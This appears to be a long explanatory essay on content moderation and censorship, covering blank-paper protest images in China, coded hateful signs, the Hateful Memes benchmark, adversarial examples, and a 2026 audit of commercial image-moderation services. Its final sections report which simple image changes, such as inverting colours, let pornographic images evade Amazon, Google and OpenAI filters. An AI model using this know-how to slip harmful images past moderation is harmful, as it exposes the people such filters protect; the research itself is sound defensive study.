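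People sometimes judge a sign by its text alone too. In September 2022, after the death of Elizabeth II, police in London told a barrister with a blank sheet of paper that they would arrest him if he wrote "Not My King" on it. But people can also consider who is displaying the blank paper, and when and where. Russian police did so when they arrested people with blank signs that same year. A court did so in 1924, after a newspaper in Kraków protested against censorship by including blank sheets as a special supplement. The authorities confiscated the sheets, and the court upheld the seizure on the grounds that the blank pages ridiculed the authorities "without presenting definite facts".

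The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is only as good as they are.

### Is the text really empty?

Premise 3 holds even though some holiday photographs include text, such as a hotel sign. The argument requires only one harmless picture without text, and people post enormous numbers of them.

Premise 2 holds for a close-up of a sheet of paper but not for many photographs of actual protests, where OCR may find words on a street sign, on a jacket or in a watermark added by an app. If one of those words is on the list, the filter blocks the picture, but it still hasn't detected the blank sheet. It would also block a tourist's photograph of the same street sign, and it would pass a picture of the same protester taken a few steps away.

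The premise also fails when people share the symbol as an emoji. Quartz reported that users posted white-square emojis as well as pictures. An emoji looks like a small picture, but a computer stores it as a character with its own code, as it does the letter A. A message made only of emojis is therefore text, even though it contains no words, and an operator can put the emoji on a keyword list. Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, had already done something like this. Researchers told CNN (2017) that the platform blocked users from posting the candle emoji after the dissident Liu Xiaobo died that year.

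### What else do filters use?

Premise 1 is the weakest because few large platforms decide from extracted text alone. WeChat's second filter, for example, uses a list of banned pictures. Platforms can also use the caption, the comments, the account and the poster's location.

WeChat's blocking depended on more than the picture itself. The best evidence is in Citizen Lab's *Remembering Liu Xiaobo* (2017), which found that the app hid some posted pictures only from accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers. Blocking also varied by setting, as it did in the later tests. Of 119 pictures tested in both settings the day after Liu's death, WeChat blocked 74 on Moments but only 19 in chats between two people.

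Captions and comments are the easiest addition because they are already text. A keyword filter can catch a photograph of a blank sheet if the person posting it adds the hashtag "white paper". Friends can also expose the post by accident if they mention Urumqi in the comments. ASPI reports that Chinese platforms also use dashboards that show staff when the use of sensitive terms suddenly rises. A reviewer could then find a wordless picture through the conversation around it.

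Some commercial filters also consider an account's history. Tencent describes a system that scores users' behaviour for risk and penalises repeat violations more heavily, and Baidu's product also escalates its responses to repeat offenders, according to ASPI. Such a system might restrict a picture from a frequent offender but allow the same picture from a new account. These descriptions come from the companies themselves and do not show how any platform treated blank sheets in 2022.

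Evidence about location is harder to interpret. *Toward automatic censorship detection in microblogs* (2014) cites a study in which Weibo had deleted 16.25% of a random sample of messages, but up to 53% of those from some provinces. Weibo may have applied stricter rules there, or people in those provinces may have written more about forbidden subjects. The same study found that Weibo deleted whole chains of reposts that began with a single sensitive post. Weibo could therefore delete a harmless-looking picture because it was part of such a chain.

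Navaki Arefi (2019), in *Assessing Post Deletion in Sina Weibo*, studied pictures and words together, using 994 posts and a separate set of 18,966 images in 14 subject categories. Sentiment, the emotional tone of a post, was the only factor consistently correlated with censorship across subjects. This correlation does not show that Weibo had a program to measure sentiment. Deleted posts had stayed up for three hours on average, whereas WeChat's automatic image filter took seconds. People may therefore have made many of the decisions on Weibo, although a slow queue of automatic checks could cause the same delay.

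With these additions, the filter's decision becomes something like *g*(*t*(*x*), *v*(*x*), *c*, *a*, *l*), where *v*(*x*) stands for visual features of the picture, *c* for the words around it, *a* for the account and *l* for the location. The filter can now treat the blank sheet and the holiday photo differently even though neither contains text, because they can differ in any of the other four inputs. The argument now applies only to posts that match on every input, which will still get the same result. How much that matters depends on how often a protest post and an innocent one match in this way. Photographs of a blank sheet and a beach have different visual features, but photographs of a protester's blank sheet and a stationery shop's may not.

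More inputs also make it harder to tell what the filter has detected. If a platform blocks a photograph because the account has a high risk score, it might also have blocked a photograph of a beach from that account.

### No symbol, or a new symbol?

Some descriptions of the protest treat the paper as the absence of a symbol, which leaves censors with nothing to ban. This was close to true when the student in Nanjing first held up her sheet. Few people in mainland China would have connected plain paper with lockdowns, so viewers had to infer her meaning from the scene. A censor listing forbidden symbols the day before would have had no reason to include blank paper.

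Within days, blank paper had become a symbol in the same sense as a flag or a ribbon, an object whose meaning people know from earlier uses. People gave the protests names such as the "White Paper Revolution" and "A4", after the size of the sheet. Prakash reports that a stationery company had to deny rumours that it would stop selling A4 paper in the interest of national security. Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, noted a picture of Winnie the Pooh, a character people in China use to mock Xi, looking in confusion at a blank sheet. The artist could rely on the audience to know what the sheet stood for.

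The blank sheet was hardest to filter while its meaning still depended on the occasion. Once it became a symbol, it was more useful to protesters, because one person could hold up a sheet or post a white square without a crowd or a recent event to explain it. But censors could also recognise the symbol and add its name, its emoji and its best-known photographs to their lists. Liu Lipeng, a former censor who now criticises the system, told Soo that "every idea used successfully once will be discovered by censors the next time".

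Leaving the paper blank still had some value after that. A protester could point out in court that nothing was written on it, and anyone who objected had to explain what was wrong with a piece of paper. In the Nanjing video, onlookers ask, "What threat does the white paper pose?" and nobody answers them.

### The empty chair

WeChat had blocked a symbol without text five years earlier. At the Nobel Peace Prize ceremony in 2010, an empty chair represented Liu Xiaobo, who was in prison in China. An empty chair is as ordinary as a sheet of paper, and only people who know the story connect it with Liu. After his death on 13 July 2017, Citizen Lab sent a cartoon of an empty chair from a foreign account to a mainland one in a one-to-one chat, and the image never arrived.

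WeChat's decisions that week show that writing in a picture was neither necessary for blocking nor enough to cause it. The app blocked that cartoon, which had no words. It also blocked screenshots of the official announcement of Liu's death, which the government itself had published. But it allowed a photograph of the covers of two books banned in China, one of them a biography of Liu, although OCR should have had a fair chance of extracting their titles.

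In 2017, Citizen Lab could not say how WeChat chose which pictures to block. China Watch Canada's *China’s Censors Can Now Erase Images Mid-Transmission* (2017) reports that activists had noticed one image disappearing while a similar one in different colours got through. This suggested that WeChat was comparing images with particular stored files, and tests that Citizen Lab published a year later also pointed to a list of pictures. So somebody had probably put the empty-chair cartoon on the list, and its removal doesn't show that WeChat could recognise empty chairs in general. No one reported trying a new photograph of an empty chair, which might well have passed.

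A list suits the cartoon because everyone shares the same drawing. Photographs of blank paper are harder to list because, like the protest videos, they have many originals.

Fingerprints also work poorly on the plain white squares that people posted, even though the squares look much alike. The method in Ofcom's example compares each part of a picture with the average brightness, and in a perfectly white picture every part equals the average. The code then depends only on how the program handles ties, so an all-black picture gets the same code. If compression has left faint specks in the white, the specks determine which parts count as brighter, and two squares that look identical can get very different codes. The pHash fingerprint has a similar problem, because a plain picture contains almost no patterns to measure.

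A programmer could add a rule that blocks any picture in which nearly every pixel is white. The rule would need no text or list and would catch white squares quite reliably, but it would also block blank pages scanned by mistake. It would miss most photographs of a person holding a sheet, because the paper fills only part of the frame.

### What happened to the pictures

Prakash wrote at the time that blank paper let protesters express their views without censors blocking their pictures online. This reasonably described what people hoped for, but it later proved inaccurate as an account of what happened.

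Censors first targeted the words associated with the protests. By the morning of Sunday 27 November, they had blocked the hashtag "white paper exercise", according to Dazed. 21st Century Chronicle quotes Kerry Allen, the BBC's China media analyst, as saying that searches for "blank sheet of paper" and "white paper" were returning few results. The BBC's *How China's Covid protests are being silenced* reported that Weibo was also restricting searches for "A4", and that some users had moved on to "A3". Searches for "Shanghai" and "Urumqi", which had produced tens of millions of results on Weibo, now produced hundreds.

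Within days, censors moved to contain images of white paper, Soo reported for the Associated Press. On 1 December, a search for "white paper" on Weibo returned mostly posts that criticised the protests, and no pictures of a single blank sheet or of people holding up blank sheets.

| What people posted | What a text filter gets | What observers reported |
|---|---|---|
| The words "white paper" or "A4" | The words | Few results in Weibo searches |
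| The hashtag "white paper exercise" | The hashtag | Blocked by 27 November |
| A white-square emoji | One character | Widespread use, but no count of removals |
| A photograph of a blank sheet | Nothing, unless it has a caption or a sign in view | None in a Weibo search on 1 December |

This is enough to reject the claim that blank sheets cannot be censored. The argument from empty text still holds, because it concerns filters that use only text from the picture, and Chinese platforms had other methods. Index on Censorship described the protesters' advantage more accurately when it said the paper avoided the language censors were targeting. It reported in the same article that posts about blank paper were already disappearing.

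### What nobody measured

Nearly everything that observers measured in those weeks was a search result, which is useful but indirect evidence. Chauncey Jung, who used to work for Chinese internet companies, told Soo that platforms leave some censored posts in place but make them visible only to their authors or drop them from search. A picture missing from the results on 1 December might still have been on somebody's page.

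A photograph with no caption, hashtag or writing in it contains nothing for a text search to match, so a search for "white paper" might not have found it even if Weibo had left it alone. The search shows that Weibo had suppressed, or at least hidden, pictures posted with those words, but it provides very little evidence about how Weibo treated photographs without any words.

Statements about how the platforms censored the posts are inferences. Jung, who knew the industry, offered the informed opinion that censors would have used a range of tools, with a mixture of people and AI. Index on Censorship wrote that the number of posts had overwhelmed "AI censorship by China's Great Firewall". But the Great Firewall blocks foreign websites, whereas platforms such as Weibo remove posts from their own services, and the article gives no evidence of how well either worked.

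The pictures could have disappeared for several reasons. Keyword filters may have caught their captions, staff may have added the most popular photographs to a list, engineers may have trained a classifier on examples of people holding paper, or reviewers may have deleted the pictures they came across. Any of these would have produced a few days of confusion followed by a drop in visible pictures. Human reviewers were probably important, at least at the start, because somebody had to notice that paper had become political. In 2025, ASPI was still finding job advertisements from Chinese companies for content reviewers with "political acumen" and an eye for online trends.

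No published study seems to have tested a platform's filters on these photographs. A researcher could have used Citizen Lab's method, posting new photographs of a blank sheet without captions and checking whether they appeared. Posting the same photographs with a caption would have shown the effect of the words. Similar photographs of someone holding a white pizza box would have shown whether the filter was reacting to the paper or to any pale rectangle. Running these tests in the last week of November and again a month later would have shown whether the filters had changed.

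Two later studies used related pictures but tested chatbots rather than platforms. ASPI showed AI models 160 politically sensitive images, eleven of them from the White Paper protests, and asked what each one likely meant. ASPI describes the White Paper group as including anti-lockdown messages as well as blank paper, so even a separate score for that group would not show how the models handled sheets without text. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) used 200 images on ten subjects, including protest, and asked nine models only to describe what was visible.

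One of ASPI's results is relevant to platforms because it seems to come from a filter placed around the model. Qwen answered only 85% of requests about a control group when accessed through Alibaba's cloud service, but all of them when an American company hosted it. The control group was mostly protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches. ASPI infers that Alibaba's filter treats protest in general as sensitive. Such a filter could block a photograph of a crowd with blank paper because of the crowd, but a photograph of a single sheet on a desk would not contain that trigger.

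## Meaning that depends on context

A blank sheet gets past a text filter because it has no writing on it. In other posts, a filter can read every word and recognise every object but still miss the forbidden meaning. That meaning may depend on how a phrase sounds, who uses a sign, or which picture appears with a caption.

In early 2018, Chinese women wrote about sexual harassment under the hashtag #MeTooInChina, which got nearly 4.5 million clicks on Weibo in two weeks. Euronews (2018) reported that censors blocked the term and removed posts containing it. Campaigners also used "rice bunny" (米兔), which is pronounced "mi tu", and emojis of a rice bowl and a rabbit's head. A filter searching for "MeToo" misses both. Readers can understand the emojis only if they name the pictures in Chinese and notice that the names sound like "me too". People also use puns like this to spread hate. *Respecting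 Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a submission from CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism, describes an Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust in which a juice-box emoji stood for Jews.

Other signs, known as dog whistles, keep their ordinary meaning for most people but have a second meaning within a group. A milk emoji in a recipe means milk. According to the news site Worldcrunch, it can stand for white supremacy on a far-right TikTok profile, next to runes and the number 88, because some white nationalists treat the ability to digest milk as a mark of Nordic ancestry.

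A picture and a caption that are each harmless can also be offensive together. For example, "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment on its own but an insult when it captions a photograph of a skunk.

### The Hateful Memes benchmark

The skunk example comes from *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020). Their team at Facebook built a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known answers, to test whether programs could interpret pictures and words together. It contains 10,000 memes, many in groups that differ in only one part. For a hateful meme, the researchers looked for a "benign confounder", the smallest change to the picture alone or the text alone that would make it harmless. The skunk meme illustrates the method but is not in the benchmark.

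| Picture | Caption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk | "Love the way you smell today" | Mean |
| Roses | "Love the way you smell today" | Harmless |
| Skunk | "Skunks have a very particular smell" | Harmless |

A model that receives only the text can't tell the first two rows apart, so it gets one of them wrong. A model that receives only the picture has the same problem with the first and third rows. In the benchmark's test set, 20% of the memes are harmless versions of hateful memes with only the picture changed. If all the hateful originals are also in the test set, a text-only model can't exceed 80% accuracy, however well it recognises text.

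A program can also fail if it receives both parts but scores them separately and adds the scores. The researchers' other example puts "look how many people love you" on a picture of a tumbleweed, which is cruel. The same words on a picture of a crowd are kind. With "hate" instead of "love", the tumbleweed becomes reassuring and the crowd becomes cruel. Suppose a program gives each picture a score *p* and each caption a score *c*, and blocks a meme when the sum is above a threshold θ. To get all four right, it needs

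*p*(tumbleweed) + *c*(love) > θ and *p*(crowd) + *c*(hate) > θ,

*p*(crowd) + *c*(love) ≤ θ and *p*(tumbleweed) + *c*(hate) ≤ θ.

Added together, the two conditions in the first line require the four scores to total more than 2θ, and the two in the second line require them to total at most 2θ. No set of scores can satisfy both requirements, so the program has to judge each combination as a whole.

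The researchers built the benchmark from more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that were not memes left 162,000. Annotators then discarded memes with slurs, because a program can detect those from the text alone, and rebuilt the remaining candidates with licensed stock photographs that preserved the meaning. A separate group rated the results. Each finished meme took an average of 27 minutes.

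The annotators counted a meme as hateful if it attacked people for characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. Attacks on terrorist groups did not count, but equating such a group with an ethnicity or religion did. A program therefore needs some knowledge of the world as well as the ability to read captions and recognise objects. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes a meme in which the word "blast" suggests an explosion because the picture shows a man in traditional dress, whereas the same word means fun with a picture of friends dancing at a party.

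Half of the test memes are hateful, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. These were the results in 2020:

| Who or what judged the memes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained annotators | 84.7% |
| Best model using picture and text | 69.5% |
| Separate picture and text scores, averaged | 63.2% |
| Text alone | 62.8% |
| Picture alone | 52.7% |

Averaging the two scores was barely better than using the text alone, which fits the argument about adding scores. The human result is an imperfect upper limit because annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so some of their "errors" were probably reasonable disagreements about what counts as hateful.

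Facebook also ran a competition with 3,173 participants, according to *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020). *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that the organisers used VisualBERT, one of the stronger models of the time, to help choose confounders for the new test set. The validation set alone gained 140 harmless memes that VisualBERT had misclassified. The benchmark deliberately overrepresents hard cases, so an accuracy of 69.5% does not mean that the model would misclassify 30% of ordinary posts.

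### What models can do now

Trained models are now nearly as accurate as the annotators of 2020. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) reports an accuracy of 82.1%. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, reached 83.5%, the best result among the methods they compared.

Xu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small multimodal model that scored 63.4% without further training. For each training meme, another program looked up relevant background on Wikipedia and wrote explanations of the text, the picture and their combined meaning. The researchers trained the model first on these explanations, then on giving yes-or-no answers, and finally again on the examples it was least certain about. Background knowledge, such as the fact that skunks smell bad, helps with this task. Without the background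 stage, the model's accuracy was 80.4%, about three points lower than with it.

A high score on one collection of memes doesn't carry over well to another. The model that scored 82.1% got only 64.3% on Hateful Memes when trained on HarMeme, a collection of COVID-19 memes. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) describes a newer model that scored 61.1% on Hateful Memes after training on memes about LGBTQ+ people. Part of the drop may come from different definitions of harmful content, but a platform would face the same problem whenever it changed its rules.

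Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *FBHM*. They made 500 basic memes using 25 devices, such as sarcasm, altered spelling and visual metaphor, and produced ten versions of each that differed only in the group mentioned. They measured performance with macro-F1, which combines missed items and false alarms into a score for each category and then averages the two scores. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 73.6 out of 100 on Hateful Memes but 50.2 on the new set, where tossing a coin would give about 49.

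The researchers conclude that models have learned shortcuts that work only on the older collections. That is plausible, but lower scores were also to be expected because the researchers chose devices that models were known to handle badly. A small adjustment using 500 of the new memes raised the score of one model, Qwen-3, from 46.0 to 72.8 without changing its original weights. The model could evidently handle many of these memes once it had seen similar ones. But the same four researchers made both the examples and the test, so some of the gain may come from learning their style.

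General-purpose models also do worse than specialised ones on HarMeme. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* reports results on 354 HarMeme memes for general-purpose models that were near the top of a leaderboard in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.8%, GPT-5.5 69.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4%, while a model trained on HarMeme scored 88.0%. The general-purpose models had only a brief definition of "harmful" and could answer only 0 or 1, so some of their errors may come from judging harm differently rather than from misunderstanding the meme.

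*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that Qwen2-7B accurately described the literal content of a meme about a "family trip in Mexico" but missed its cruel irony.

### Coded signs on TikTok

Most adults could explain the skunk meme. Coded signs are harder because their meaning depends on knowledge that most people outside a particular group lack.

In *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe (2025) studied comments on one TikTok video, which the Daily Mail posted in January 2025. The video showed Elon Musk's speech at Donald Trump's inauguration, including an arm gesture that many viewers compared to a Nazi salute. Within days it had 70 million views and 131,000 comments. The researchers collected comments by hand and sorted them into four categories: general praise for Musk, responses in other languages, comments dividing people into insiders and outsiders,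 and far-right coded language.

The coded comments included numbers, emojis and historical references. Neo-Nazis use 88 for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Black, white and red squares stood for flags from Nazi Germany, and several commenters mentioned a marching song of the period. Some users explained the codes to newcomers. The researchers were not sure what every sign meant. They thought 23 next to a DNA emoji could refer to white superiority, since W is the 23rd letter.

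The study found such codes in use under a very popular video, but it does not count the coded comments or estimate how many TikTok had removed. Some of the content that stayed up was not coded, including "Heil Hitler" written out in full and profile pictures of Hitler. A keyword list could have caught the phrase, and a list of known pictures could have caught at least some of the portraits.

The artists Ana Zibelnik and Jakob Ganslmeier searched German-language TikTok for far-right signs and in three days found more than 1,800 accounts using them, Worldcrunch reports. Because they were looking for such accounts, the number shows how easy the accounts are to find, not how common they are. *Visual Dogwhistles in Social Media Narratives* (Ganslmeier, 2026) includes framing, body language and the way clips are edited together among the ways to send far-right messages, and none of these can be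 put on a keyword list.

People may also use a coded sign without knowing what it means. GNET (2023), a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes a TikTok trend for "gnome hunting" that had an antisemitic meaning. Many users joined in because it looked like a silly joke, and some later deleted their videos and apologised. A filter that recognised the sign could reasonably have removed those videos, but treating everyone who posted one as an extremist would have been wrong.

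### Why keyword lists lag behind

A coded sign has to spread before a platform can add it to a blocklist. At first, only a few people know that a word or emoji has a new meaning, and a moderator who sees it has no reason to object. Others copy it until most of the group understands it. Eventually an outsider notices, perhaps a user who reports a post or a journalist who writes about the trend. The platform then blocks the sign and starts removing posts, and the group moves to another sign. Maldita.es' *Coded language and memes* (2025) cites UNESCO as saying that keywords for Holocaust denial are hard to keep up with because the vocabulary is "constantly evolving".

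The speed of replacement matters as much as the speed of listing. Suppose that a group uses a sign at a steady rate for *L* days before the platform lists it, and for another *S* days before switching to a new one. The list misses a share of

*L* / (*L* + *S*)

of the posts. If listing takes 30 days and switching takes three, the list misses 30 out of 33 posts, or about 91%. Cutting the delay to ten days would still leave it missing 77%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a list can be accurate and still catch little of what people are posting now.

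Worldcrunch reports that TikTok showed a warning to anyone who searched for a phrase that neo-Nazis use to allude to an SS symbol. Searching for a slight variation already in use still led to accounts with that symbol as their profile picture.

A list of known signs can still help a censor or moderator even when it lags behind the signs people are using. Each change of sign splits the audience, because some people keep searching for the old one and others don't recognise the new one. This harms a campaign that wants to reach strangers more than it harms a small group whose members can tell one another what has changed.

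### Moderators can learn the signs too

If millions of people understand a sign, the people running a filter can learn its meaning too, as Chinese censors did with blank paper. The #MeToo nickname "rice bunny" had a discussion page on Weibo with more than 2.2 million views, according to Business Insider's *China's #MeToo movement changes its slogan to 'Rice Bunny'*. Women often posted the hashtag next to #MeTooInChina, as the World Economic Forum (2018) noted, which made its meaning easy to work out. By 27 February, *From #MeToo to #RiceBunny* (2018), published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, had explained the pun in English. It described the nickname as a way of both publicising the campaign and avoiding censorship, but these aims conflict because publicity also reaches censors.

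The same applies to the TikTok users who explained far-right codes in public comments. Sharing a sign with fewer people can keep it secret for longer, but it also limits the sign's reach.

Software can also keep up by consulting new examples. *Robust Adaptation* describes a system that finds the most similar memes in a labelled collection and classifies each new meme by a vote among their labels. Moderators could add to the collection without retraining the model. When the researchers trained the model on Hateful Memes and tested it on HarMeme, the model alone was 60.3% accurate, but voting with labelled HarMeme examples raised this to 81.7%. When they trained it on HarMeme and tested it on Hateful Memes, voting raised accuracy only from 64.3% to 69.3%. Similar examples are probably less helpful on Hateful Memes because a hateful meme may closely resemble its harmless confounder. In both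 cases, somebody still had to collect and label the examples.

A classifier can also recognise a symbol without identifying what it means in a particular post. In *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined two posts that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. Meta's internal guidance already listed the monkey emoji as a possible racist comparison. One post, from Brazil, added the names of football clubs to a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The other was a comment under a video condemning racism in Ireland.

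Meta's software flagged both posts for assessment. It classified the Brazilian one as acceptable and took no action on the Irish one because it couldn't identify the comment as English with enough confidence. Users reported the posts 74 times in total. When some of them appealed, human reviewers left both posts up, and Meta removed them only after the Board took up the cases. Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews and a fault that had sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. The Board asked Meta to check its training data regularly and update it with new hateful uses of emojis in all languages.

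Deborah Schnabel, who directs the Anne Frank Education Center in Frankfurt, told Worldcrunch that platforms show little inclination to act even on signs that researchers have publicly documented. This reluctance could explain why well-known codes survive, since the lag in updating keyword lists can't.

### The same sign without the forbidden meaning

Once a platform knows that a phrase or emoji has a coded meaning, the number of innocent posts that a ban would block depends on how often people use it in its ordinary sense. Suppose that "rice bunny" appears in 10,000 posts and 9,500 of them concern #MeToo. A censor who bans the phrase blocks 500 unrelated posts. Now suppose that a million posts contain a milk emoji and 2,000 of them use it as a racist code. Banning the emoji would block 499 innocent posts for every coded one. These figures are invented too, but people do discuss milk far more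 often than rice bunnies.

A platform can block fewer harmless posts by blocking only combinations of signs, such as the milk emoji with runes and the number 88. This would leave recipes up, but it would miss anyone who used the emoji without the other signs.

Even in discussions of race, people can use the same emoji for opposite purposes. The Oversight Board looked at the 150 public posts with the monkey emoji that attracted the most engagement over a year on Facebook, and the top 150 on Instagram. Most were monkey videos, memes or pranks. In posts about Black people, some users meant the emoji as an insult, while others used it to describe or condemn racism. Some apparently Black users applied it to themselves, often as a joke, which can be a way of reclaiming an insult. The Board could not verify who these users were, and a moderator looking at a single post usually can't either.

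Quotation causes a similar problem. Someone who reports abuse may need to repeat what the abuser said, and someone who explains a code has to show it. Worldcrunch's article includes a glossary of far-right emojis, numbers and phrases, so a filter that blocked every listed sign would block the article that warns readers about them.

Counter-speech, which answers or criticises hateful speech, often uses the same words. Bhaskar and colleagues found that every model whose errors they analysed wrongly flagged harmless counter-speech. The models apparently gave more weight to hostile words near a group's name than to the speaker's objection to them. An adjustment that greatly improved Qwen-3's overall score only partly fixed this. The researchers consider this the most serious error for fairness because it can silence people defending the group under attack.

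People sometimes disagree about what a phrase or symbol itself means. Critics regard the pro-Palestinian phrase "from the river to the sea" as a call to destroy Israel, while many of its users regard it as a call for Palestinian freedom. The Oversight Board considered three Facebook posts containing the phrase and found signs of solidarity with Palestinians but no call for violence or exclusion, according to Axios' *Meta oversight board rules pro-Palestinian phrase not hate speech violation* (2024).

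Meta told the Board that its classifiers prioritise explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals, particularly because the meaning of emojis depends so much on context. It also uses large language models to recheck posts, mainly those that other systems have already flagged for removal. This could keep up a quotation or counter-speech that a classifier has wrongly flagged. It would not have helped with the Brazilian post, which the classifier had already let through.

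## Altered images and trained classifiers

A classifier that blocked a photograph may let through a copy with added noise or no colour, even though people can still see what it shows. This differs from using coded signs, which change what a picture means to a particular audience without altering the picture itself. Matching against a list of known pictures fails when a copy's layout differs too much from the stored one. A trained classifier doesn't compare images with stored copies, so its failures need a different explanation.

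### What a classifier learns from its training images

Training rewards a classifier for matching people's labels but does not limit it to the features people use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a classifier does not inherently favour a tail or a pair of ears over other patterns that predict the label equally well. Those patterns can include ones too faint for people to see.

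They define a feature as a number *f*(*x*) computed from an image *x*. Let the label *y* be +1 for unsafe images and −1 for safe ones. A feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average, and it is robust if the average stays positive even after someone makes the worst permitted small change to every image. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *b* + Σ *w*·*f*(*x*).

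The classifier adds up weighted features and labels an image "unsafe" if the total is positive. Ordinary training gives weight to any useful feature, whether or not it is robust. An alteration can remove or reverse the fragile features, which may change the sign of the total even though everything a person would notice is still there.

Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that a trained classifier gave each one a wrong label, then relabelled the photographs to match. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with a dog marked as a cat, for example. But a new classifier trained only on these photographs did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It must have learned from patterns that people can't see, so those patterns carry real information about what a photograph shows.

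*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some altered images exploit a weakness specific to one trained model, rather than faint patterns that other models may also have learned. Such an image would probably not mislead a second model, whereas an image that uses the faint patterns can mislead two models that both learned them.

### Optimised changes and ordinary ones

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that someone has altered by calculation to mislead a model. Given an image *x* and a network *f*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that produced a wrong label *l* of their choice:

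minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) showed that a small, optimised change to an image could make a trained network misclassify it. Such a change existed for every image tested and was usually too slight to see. One well-known network classified a series of photographs altered in this way as ostriches. Random noise was much less effective. In a test with handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when noise had made the digits hard for people to read, whereas much smaller optimised changes made it wrong every time.

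Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this mainly to networks behaving largely like weighted sums. Suppose, in a simple case, that a classifier multiplies each of *n* pixels by a weight of size *w*, positive or negative, and adds up the results. Changing every pixel by a small amount *e*, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by *nwe*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only √*n* · *we*. With a million pixels, the chosen changes therefore move the score 1,000 times as far as random ones typically do.

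Calculating an optimised change requires information about the model, which companies that run filters rarely release. Someone could calculate the change on a substitute model instead, and Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their altered images also misled other networks. But *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) found that such changes lose much of their effect when the substitute differs from the target in design or training data.

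Ordinary changes to an image, such as noise, blur or lost colour, require no knowledge of the filter. Researchers measure their effects separately from those of worst-case changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), for example, presents a benchmark that covers common corruptions but not worst-case ones.

For content moderation, ordinary changes such as cropping may matter more than imperceptible ones. Much of the research on adversarial examples assumes that the alteration must be unnoticeable, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that people evading a filter seldom need this. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping or a recording of a television screen because they can still follow the fight. Someone who posts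 an intimate picture to harass a person only needs the victim to be recognisable.

Inverting an image's colours leaves its content plain to people but could once make classifiers fail almost completely. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained a network on German traffic signs. Its accuracy was 98.54% on ordinary images and 12.66% on the same images with their colours inverted. The accuracy of ten people who sorted a sample of the signs fell only from 98.48% to 97.31%. The network's larger drop is probably due to its training images, in which every sign of one type has nearly the same colours. A network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, which come in many colours, had a smaller drop, from 84.01% to 47.88%.

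Current multimodal models cope much better. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine openly available ones on two sets of questions about pictures. Inverting the colours lowered average accuracy by 10.1 percentage points on the first set, where the models had scored between 85% and 91%, and by 1.4 points on the second. Removing colour lowered it by 3.2 and 0.4 points respectively. The models could answer many questions in the second set from the text alone, so the smaller losses there don't mean that they recognised those pictures better. Removing the pictures entirely lowered accuracy by only 11.9 points on that set, compared with 46.7 on the first.

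### The audit of July 2026

None of those tests involved a working moderation filter. In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues published an audit of three that companies can rent: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They sent the services about 600,000 requests and tested seven simple image changes, none of which they optimised against a model. Three are fixed: converting to greyscale, inverting the colours, and swapping the red, green and blue channels. The other four, two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise, vary in strength.

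A service might pass an altered picture because of the alteration or because it would have passed the original too. To separate these cases, the researchers first submitted every picture unaltered and kept only the ones that the service flagged. For a change *T*, with *f*(*x*) as the service's verdict on picture *x*, the evasion rate is

E(*T*) = (number of pictures with *f*(*x*) = unsafe and *f*(*T*(*x*)) = safe) ÷ (number of pictures with *f*(*x*) = unsafe).

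The comparison of all three services used 1,000 pornographic images.

| Service | Flagged unaltered | Evasion rate, greyscale | Evasion rate, channels swapped | Evasion rate, colours inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 962 | 1.77% | 3.12% | 43.97% |
| Google | 985 | 1.12% | 0.81% | 6.29% |
| OpenAI | 912 | 4.17% | 1.32% | 8.11% |

OpenAI's service flagged 912 of the original images and missed 88. Inverting the colours made it miss 74 of the 912, an evasion rate of 8.11%. If it still misses the other 88, the total rises to 162. This is an upper limit, because inversion might make the service flag some of the 88, which the evasion rate does not count. On the same assumption, Google's misses rise from 15 to 77 and Amazon's from 38 to 461. OpenAI's evasion rate is only slightly higher than Google's, and with samples of this size the difference could be chance. But OpenAI's service would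 miss about twice as many inverted images as Google's, mostly because it missed more of the originals.

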